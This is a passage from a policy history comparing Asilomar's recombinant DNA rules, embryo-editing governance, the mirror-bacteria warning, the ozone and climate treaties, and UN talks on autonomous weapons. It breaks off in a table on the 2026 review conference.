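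The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched experiments to four levels of containment.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA of bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
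| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The participants agreed to put off a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs. They deliberately made the precautions strict and expected to change them, because they thought many of the hazards might turn out less serious than they feared.

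### What the organisers kept off the agenda

David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened the Asilomar meeting by saying that the new technique was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group had drafted a call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out of their statement. Asked why, Baltimore said that some participants saw a ban on any experiment as a philosophical question about free inquiry. Berg proposed instead that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and the meeting adopted his proposal.

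Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger on germ weapons, was not at Asilomar. His knowledge would have been useful, but the treaty the working group wanted largely existed already. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The convention had no inspectors, and the working group's wording would not have added any.

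The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subjects, but the lawyers talked mainly about liability and regulation. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The meeting did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner later recalled that most people read it and threw it away.

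The participants also did not know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the technique Cohen and Boyer had invented. The South Seattle Emerald reports that one organiser knew but kept quiet, fearing the news would make the meeting look like an attempt to restart profitable work. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the universities and the inventors.

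### From a show of hands to national rules

The day after the meeting closed, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In 1976 the NIH replaced them with detailed guidelines, which built on the report of one of the Asilomar working groups. A university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants.

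European scientists took the same ideas home. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the role of EMBO, a European organisation of molecular biologists, whose delegates reported to member governments in July 1975. EMBO set up its own advisory committee in January 1976. Britain, France and other countries adopted similar national rules, which differed in some details.

National funders could manage without a treaty for several reasons. Most of the work took place in universities that depended on public grants, so a few agencies could reach nearly everyone doing it. An escaped germ would also infect a country's own laboratory staff first, so a government had good reason to enforce precautions even if its neighbours did not, whereas giving up missiles on its own would have weakened it. Finally, scientists had to publish their methods to get credit for their discoveries, which let other countries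 check the work at no expense. None of this applied to the Soviet weapons laboratories, where the state funded work on germs because they were dangerous and kept the results secret.

The rules grew looser as the evidence improved. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists dismissed the idea that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into an epidemic germ. The NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, when companies were already preparing to make insulin in bacteria. Evidence and commercial interest both favoured looser rules, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But in 1991 Fredrickson noted that none of the hazards the scientists had debated had appeared, which makes the relaxation easier to defend. He also found that parts of the 1975 agreement were still in the American guidelines.

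### Keeping legislators out

Critics have long argued that the scientists' real aim was to prevent others from regulating them. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that he and his colleagues had warned the scientists that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists did not act. The historian Susan Wright, in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, says she thinks the meeting served to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses.

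The timing supports part of her case. Seven months before Asilomar, Berg's group had asked the NIH to write guidelines, so the participants did not choose between the NIH and some other regulator. The NIH was also the conference's main sponsor. It now both promoted and regulated biomedical research, and its rules did not bind companies that took no federal money.

The scientists' public warning drew attention to a hazard that few politicians had heard of, which would have been an odd way to keep legislators out. Congressional hearings, several bills, town meetings and lawsuits followed Asilomar, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard. Congress passed none of the bills. The scientists had also accepted a halt of several months and a shortage of high-containment laboratories, which a purely self-interested group would have avoided.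 Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who listed the meeting's failings, suggested inviting health organisations and environmental groups, but admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the discussion.

Both accounts can be true, because scientists who wanted to be left alone had a strong motive to write rules that would satisfy the public. Without the Asilomar meeting, the NIH would probably still have regulated the work, since its committee already existed, but it would have taken longer, and biologists abroad would have had less reason to accept rules that Americans had drafted alone. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, *Science*, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, not its specific rules. Others have copied that model, including the AI researchers who met at the same centre in 2017 to agree on principles for their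 field.

### Human embryos, 2015 to 2026

In 2012 biologists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. When doctors use it to treat a patient's blood cells, the changes die with the patient, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington, held by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the US academies of science and medicine, and Britain's Royal Society.

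The organisers agreed that laboratory research should continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was acceptably safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. They proposed a continuing international forum but did not name anyone to judge whether these conditions had been met.

Embryo editing looks easier to control than recombinant DNA, but the scientists who signed the statement controlled laboratories, not the fertility clinics that implant embryos. *Trust in Science* explains that work with recombinant bacteria is itself hazardous because the microbes can escape and multiply, which makes research hard to separate from use. An edited embryo in a dish cannot infect anyone, so the line between research and use falls at implantation. Fertility clinics are often private businesses, and they need neither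 research grants nor publications to carry out implantations.

In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for a second summit, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection from the father. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had alerted the authorities. The summit's organisers called the work deeply disturbing, but said in the same statement that it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials.

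In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and said that he had acted for fame and profit. China's guidelines had already forbidden what he did, but they carried no serious penalty. The government then amended its criminal code to make such conduct a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and the change took effect in 2021. His announcement thus led to a firmer national rule than the 2015 statement had.

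In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including China and the United States, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They included Berg and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of the CRISPR tool. They wanted each government to promise to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and to allow it afterwards only following public notice and debate. They did not ask for a treaty or a permanent ban. The director of the NIH supported the idea, but other leading scientists, including Baltimore, disliked the word "moratorium" and preferred to set strict conditions. Scientists had been nearly unanimous in 1975, and their disagreement in 2019 gave governments an excuse to wait.

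There is still no global treaty. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes to the human genome, but only about thirty European states, not including Britain or Germany, have joined. In 2020 the philosopher Françoise Baylis, another signatory of the moratorium call, and her colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and that none explicitly permitted them. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used annual budget laws to stop regulators from considering trials of such pregnancies. These national rules have probably done more than any statement to prevent further births, but a clinic could still move to a country that has none.

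The technology has since improved. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, which alters individual letters of DNA and which, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026), is often superior to earlier CRISPR methods. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to work on embryo editing. In the 1970s, companies that wanted to use recombinant DNA had to recruit university biologists who had accepted the Asilomar rules, but a company that wants to edit embryos today can hire people who never signed anything and look for the most permissive country.

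South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 that appeared to allow heritable editing, then withdrew the relevant section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation began in October 2026. In the same month, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules. Eight years earlier, He Jiankui had gone ahead with heritable editing despite rules that could not be enforced.

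### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. In principle, biologists could one day build a whole bacterium from them.

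In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in natural bacteria. They included researchers in China and the United States, and Kate Adamala, an American biologist who had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. They reasoned that immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets by shape and so might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants while nothing in nature kept its numbers down. Most of its food would have the wrong handedness, but the scientists pointed out that some nutrients have no handedness and that ordinary bacteria can already grow on them. They asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror bacteria, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

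The warning about mirror life resembles 1974 more than 2018, because it came before anyone could do the experiment and some of the people best able to do it signed. No single clinician could make a mirror bacterium, and no patients are seeking one. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass, another signatory, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

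Governments have so far done little about mirror life beyond discussing it. In 2025, advisers to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which RAND published that November, described the policy discussions as still emerging and estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

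Over such a long period, the difficulty will be deciding where to stop the research. Cells use ribosomes to build proteins. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce mirror drugs cheaply, and it would also be one of the main components of a mirror bacterium. The 38 scientists can persuade public funders to refuse grants for the bacterium, but a drug company could develop the ribosome without a public grant.

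## The ozone treaty of 1987, with climate as the contrast

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliged its members to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging, although nobody had yet shown that they were thinning the ozone layer. The CFC industry needed no public grants and had spent a decade arguing against regulation. In 1992 many of the same governments, advised through the same UN agencies, signed a climate convention with no binding emissions cuts. By then two conferences had issued well-known joint statements on the climate, whereas the chemists who warned about ozone had relied mainly on research papers and commissioned assessments.

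### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of two. Most of it is spread thinly through the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. CFCs seemed ideal industrial chemicals because they neither burn nor poison anyone, and almost nothing breaks them down. For the same reason they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

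- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step leaves the chlorine atom free to react again, so one atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, worked out the chain reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone, but they thought the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were carrying chlorine there. Benedick (2005), the treaty's chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that their paper drew heavy criticism from industry and from other scientists. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1995.

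### From the paper to the protocol

American consumers reacted first, and many stopped buying CFC sprays in the mid-1970s. In 1977 the United States began to ban them. American manufacturers then complained that European rivals had gained an unfair advantage (Grundmann 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*).

International action was slower. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued a scientific statement on ozone in 1975, the closest thing in this case to a famous warning. Treaty talks opened in Stockholm in January 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which several of them had already banned. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, which it had already adopted and which left its factories room to produce more. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed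 its 21 original backers to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result, which no model had predicted. According to Benedick, the computers handling satellite data had been rejecting readings that low as errors. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect, and ozone began to collapse only after chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion.

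Meanwhile NASA was coordinating the most thorough review so far, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Its *Introduction and Science Summary* (Cox, Wofsy and colleagues) lists about 150 contributors from eleven countries, all Western or allied except Brazil. The review predicted that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, the ozone layer would eventually thin by 5 to 8 per cent in simpler models and about 9 per cent in more detailed ones. One calculation gave a loss of 5.7 per cent with an uncertainty of 5.4. When the modellers also assumed more carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, some runs showed almost no loss. Measurements around the world had shown no significant global trend in ozone between 1970 and 1983.

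A few years earlier, governments had received forecasts of greater ozone loss. The European Commission (1980) put the American estimates of the loss at about 16.5 per cent, with a range of 5 to 28. The WMO's 1981 review predicted a loss of up to about 15 per cent by the middle of the next century, according to Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues.

| Date of finding | Ozone loss | What governments did next |
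|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | about 16.5 per cent, forecast | Opened talks on a convention |
| 1981 | up to 15 per cent, forecast | Agreed on research, without cuts (1985) |
| 1985 | 5 to 9 per cent, forecast | Agreed to halve CFCs (1987) |
| 1988 | 1.7 to 3 per cent, measured in the north | Agreed to end CFC production (1990) |

Formal negotiations on a protocol began in December 1986, and more than twenty countries signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It limited each member's annual consumption of CFCs to 80 per cent of its 1986 level and then, from July 1998, to 50 per cent (FCDO 1990). It also covered halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

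The signatories were acting on a theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over populated latitudes, and most scientists still thought the Antarctic hole might be a natural anomaly. An expedition was flying through the hole during the negotiations, but its first results came out about two weeks after the signing.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists who had re-analysed nearly all the ground and satellite records, reported that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, with larger winter losses than the models had predicted. The panel wrote that the evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine as the main cause of the Antarctic hole, but that CFCs might explain the northern losses "wholly, or in part". Benedick says that the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", which is stronger than the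 panel's own wording. In response to the report, DuPont, the largest producer, announced within days that it would stop making CFCs.

### What changed between Vienna and Montreal

Scholars disagree about why the protocol succeeded. Much the same governments failed to agree on cuts in March 1985 and agreed on them thirty months later, so an explanation that relies only on conditions already present in 1985 is incomplete.

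Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the treaty to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members persuaded individuals, gained control of some decision-making channels and, above all, swayed the United States and DuPont. The timing fits his account, since a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, after that year's major scientific assessment but eighteen months before there was proof of harm.

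The companies had other reasons to move. In October 1986 and again in 1987, senators introduced bills under which the United States would have cut CFCs alone and restricted imports from countries that did not. Manufacturers facing that prospect were better off with a treaty that also bound their European competitors. Benedick told a hearing in May 1987 that the bills were helping him in the negotiations.

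European producers had read the same assessment and kept resisting. Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. In 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, and American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the question settled one way or the other, funded it instead. Haas can account for this, since his theory predicts that experts succeed where they have access, but it means the science persuaded governments only where someone inside government was ready to use it. Luck also helped, because the Community's position was prepared by a committee of the past, present and next holders of its presidency, and Britain's turn on the committee ended in mid-1987, leaving members more open to strict limits.

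In *Ozone Discourses*, the political scientist Karen Litfin argues that Haas treats knowledge too much like a finished product that experts hand over. According to the India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, she thinks the outcome depended on how competing groups framed and interpreted the same findings. The falling forecasts in the table support her. If governments had simply responded to the predicted loss, they would have acted in 1981. By 1987 American officials were talking less about the models' percentages and more about chlorine itself, which anyone could measure. The two main CFCs were increasing by about 5 per cent a year, enough to double the amount in fourteen years. They would stay in the air for roughly 75 and 110 years, so waiting for proof meant living with the damage for about a century.

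Litfin's account also helps explain the ozone hole's influence. Negotiators set the hole aside because nobody could explain it, yet it appeared between the failure at Vienna and the success at Montreal, and it gave newspapers a picture that a 5 per cent forecast could not. Some retellings get this order wrong. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, dates the discovery to two months after the treaty, which would rule the hole out as an influence. However, the influence of framing is harder to test than that of a lobbying campaign, because a frame that wins will look persuasive afterwards.

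The Belfer Center's *One Expert's Opinion* (2003) introduced the policy scholar Edward Parson's book on the subject as a model for other environmental problems. Parson gives more weight to the assessments as institutions. Around 1980, at least six or seven reviews of the ozone question appeared within about two years. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the work, told Gibson (2015) that industry pointed to the differences between them. He wanted a single international document rather than separate German, British and American versions. In the spring of 1987, UNEP had modellers compare the rival proposals for controls. The models agreed well enough for UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, to tell delegates that opponents could no longer hide behind scientific disagreement.

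Grundmann doubts that science speaking "with one voice" explains Montreal, because the most important report came a year later. His objection is fair about proof of harm, but the 1985 assessment was useful without proving harm, because people could no longer choose whichever review they liked best. Parson's other candidate is the panels of engineers and economists that advise the protocol's members on substitutes. They began work only after the signing, so they cannot have caused it, but they matter for the later revisions. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, lists a new scientific assessment before each major revision of the treaty. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. The engineers' advice on which industries could manage without the gases made such dates believable.

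### The case for interests

Other scholars think that money explains more than knowledge does. Five companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs. The American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country had cut CFCs without the others, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. A government that gains even when it acts alone need not worry much about other countries cheating.

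These sums explain American enthusiasm better than any other factor, but they depended on the scientists' work. Economists could estimate the costs only after scientists had predicted how much ozone would disappear and how many cancers would follow. In 1973 the United States had the same interest in its ozone layer but did not know it. Officials in the Reagan administration also disputed the case until late, and some claimed that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. Congress and the newspapers ridiculed them, and Reagan personally confirmed the American position.

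The availability of substitutes only partly explains the treaty. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays existed in the 1970s, but CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigerators and in the cleaning of electronic circuits. Governments opposed to the treaty maintained that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. Dialogue Earth quotes a DuPont manager who saw a billion-pound market for alternatives, but he was speaking in 1988, after the treaty was signed. Litfin describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody would invest in substitutes without regulation and many people opposed regulation without substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, warns against treating the companies as merely obeying governments, because they controlled the technology that any phase-out depended on. Benedick says that the treaty set targets beyond the best technology then available,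 and that several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes four months after the signing.

The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a small producer could not profit by refusing to join. This helps explain why membership grew to more than 180 countries, though it does little to explain why the first twenty or so signed, since they wrote the penalty themselves. The fund that pays developing countries to switch from CFCs was created in 1990, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. Frank Biermann, a scholar of environmental governance whom GESDA interviewed, thinks it is still unclear whether the money or the trade penalty did more.

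The chemists' influence is as clear here as in any case so far. Without Molina, Rowland and those who followed them, no government would have had a reason to limit CFCs in 1987. The value of the joint assessment is less certain. Without it, the Antarctic findings would probably still have forced a treaty by about 1990, though perhaps a clumsier one, and each year of delay would have added chlorine that lasts for decades. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (González, Zaelke and Rockström, 2025) describes it as the only global system that people have endangered and then begun to restore.

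### The climate warnings

The science of carbon dioxide is much older than that of CFCs, but by 1985 the two subjects had begun to merge. The climate chapter of that year's ozone assessment reported that gases other than carbon dioxide, including CFCs, were now adding about as much to the greenhouse effect as carbon dioxide. Warming would therefore come sooner than people had assumed.

That October, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They attended as individuals. In a joint statement, they warned that the world could warm more in the first half of the next century than at any time in human history, and advised governments to begin considering a global convention. The sponsors then set up a small advisory group to continue the work.

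In June 1988, during a very hot North American summer, more than 300 scientists, officials and others from 46 countries met in Toronto. In their statement, they compared the possible consequences of changing the atmosphere to those of a nuclear war. They called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. The Canadian government hosted the meeting, but the target was not binding on Canada or any other country.

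By then American officials were preparing a more formal international body to assess climate science. Benedick had proposed it in the summer of 1987, before the final ozone talks, on the model of the one for ozone. He thought governments would trust it more than a small group of largely self-selected scientists. Some of the officials who had tried to get him dismissed over ozone supported the idea, hoping it would give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared that it would. Benedick was betting that governments "would sooner be co-opted by the science than vice versa".

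The WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes its working method as a model for AI researchers. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from among them, considering expertise and geography. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and the possible responses. Authors settle disagreements by discussion rather than by vote, and where they cannot agree they describe the uncertainty in standard terms. Outside experts and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for their governments to dispute the text later.

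The IPCC completed its first report in August 1990. The panel was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and predicted warming of about 0.3 degrees a decade if nothing changed. Holding carbon dioxide at its current concentration would require an immediate emissions cut of more than 60 per cent, three times what the Toronto conference had asked for. The panel wrote that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the effect unequivocally in measurements.

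Governments began negotiating a climate treaty in 1991 and signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The convention is binding, but rich countries promised only to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community had wanted a binding target, and the United States had refused one. By 2000 American greenhouse gas emissions were about 14 per cent above their 1990 level.

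### Why climate went differently

Haas told GESDA that some Americans thought Montreal had gone too fast, and that the IPCC was therefore "slow and cumbersome by design". The dates do not support the idea that this design prevented a stronger treaty in 1992. The panel reported within two years of its founding and the convention followed two years later, whereas thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. The Vienna Convention had contained no cuts either, and the climate negotiators deliberately copied its pattern of a general convention followed by a detailed protocol.

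The ozone and climate agreements diverged at the second stage. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent, and the United States never ratified it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol, citing one economic model in which Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it benefits of only $12 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values harm to later generations and to foreigners, and many economists would now put the benefits far higher. Even so, the figures give a fair idea of how the bargain looked in Washington at the time.

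Grundmann attributes the difference to the kind of problem. He calls ozone depletion "tame", meaning that everyone could recognise a solution, and climate change "wicked", meaning that people disagree even about what would count as success. For ozone, governments could either wait or phase out a few chemicals. For climate he lists twelve options, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism, and many of them conflict. Nearly all economic activity emits greenhouse gases, so many more people have a reason to object. His labels partly reflect hindsight, since European ministers in 1986 did not find CFCs a tame problem, but the difference in scale was clear from the start.

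Climate advocates may also have hurt their own case. Benedick had forbidden his delegation to exaggerate the ozone science, and he thinks some environmental groups overstated the immediate danger of warming after the hot summer of 1988 and lost credibility when cooler summers followed. Opponents cited a joint statement, the Heidelberg Appeal of 1992, as proof that scientists rejected the danger. More than 4,000 scientists signed it, including over 70 Nobel laureates, but Benedick points out that it never mentions the climate.

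### How much the superpowers' rivalry mattered

Neither case is a good test of whether scientists can bring hostile states together. The main dispute over ozone was between the United States and its European allies, whose chemical companies competed for the same customers. The Soviet Union sided with the opponents of controls, and its scientists had played no part in the 1985 assessment, which by its own account had too little information on Soviet emissions. The Soviet government wanted to finish factories already in its economic plan, and the negotiators wrote an exception for it. A country could count plants under construction if it completed them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below half a kilogram per person, according to the text on PacLII, a database of laws. NASA lists Soviet and Chinese scientists among the contributors to a later assessment, after their governments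 had begun to take part.

Matthew Paterson, another of GESDA's interviewees, thinks it helped that Reagan and Gorbachev were looking for a way out of the Cold War. That is plausible as background, but there is little sign of it in the bargaining. More important, CFCs were not a weapon, so a country that cheated would gain cheaper refrigerators but no military advantage. Scientists could also detect the gases in the air without visiting the country's factories. In 2018, for example, they found from monitoring station measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

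Rivalry was not a major obstacle to the climate convention either. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each led a working group for the first IPCC report, with a Soviet scientist in charge of the one on impacts. Rivalry became an obstacle later, between the United States and China, when cutting emissions had begun to look like a disadvantage in economic competition. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States to cut emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries, among which China was by far the largest emitter.

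## Autonomous weapons: researchers' open letters and the UN talks

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Unlike CFCs, they promise a military advantage, and the states that would have to give them up are competing to build them. AI researchers have asked governments to restrict the weapons since 2013, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, but treaty negotiations have not begun.

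### Two letters and a set of principles

In October 2013 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, issued an early appeal. More than 270 people signed it, but it got little notice. In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented another letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and this one made the news. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI, had helped organise it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the signatories at the launch. By the following January 3,037 researchers had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory.

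The letter warned that if one major power built autonomous weapons, others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would soon be cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators, becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter called for a ban that would still allow defensive systems and weapons under meaningful human control. Such a ban would be hard to verify, because inspectors will struggle to find weapons that anyone can build cheaply.

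In January 2017 the Institute invited more than a hundred researchers, lawyers, economists and others to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The organisers drew up a long list of candidate principles from earlier reports, and the participants revised it. The final text kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, a rule that favoured statements hardly anyone could object to. The eighteenth principle, a single sentence, calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and another calls for AI developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Neither includes a method for doing so.

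The third text was an August 2017 letter from company founders. They asked governments to prevent an arms race and find a way to protect everyone from the dangers, and they offered their engineers' technical advice. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries and described the letter as urging the UN to ban autonomous weapons, though its wording was milder. According to the Future of Life Institute (2017), only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban before.

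It is hard to tell how much these letters connected scientists from rival states. The organisers publicised the number of signatories and, in 2017, the number of countries they came from, but gave no separate count for China or Russia. The wording was fixed before people signed, so a Chinese engineer could sign without having debated the issue with an American, and had no duty to raise it with the Chinese government.

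### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks were already under way when the 2015 letter appeared. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". In December 2016 the members unanimously agreed to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which consists mostly of diplomats and officials. By then, nineteen states wanted an outright ban. The group's first meeting was due to begin on the day of the founders' letter, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their dues. The group first met in November 2017.

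In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were a political commitment, mostly to respect existing law. An attempt to go further failed at the December 2021 review conference. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

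Two years later the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026. This wording let states draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier structure that would prohibit weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest.

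Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but such resolutions are not binding. In November 2023, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. A third passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American reversal partly to the change of administration. Explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI, the American delegation objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

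In Geneva, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. But the draft was getting weaker. Diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that the US position had hardened and that the United States and Russia were proposing late deletions from the text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September and left the decision about a treaty to the review conference in November.

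### What the review conference decided

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) arrived proposing to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, recorded how the text changed afterwards.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
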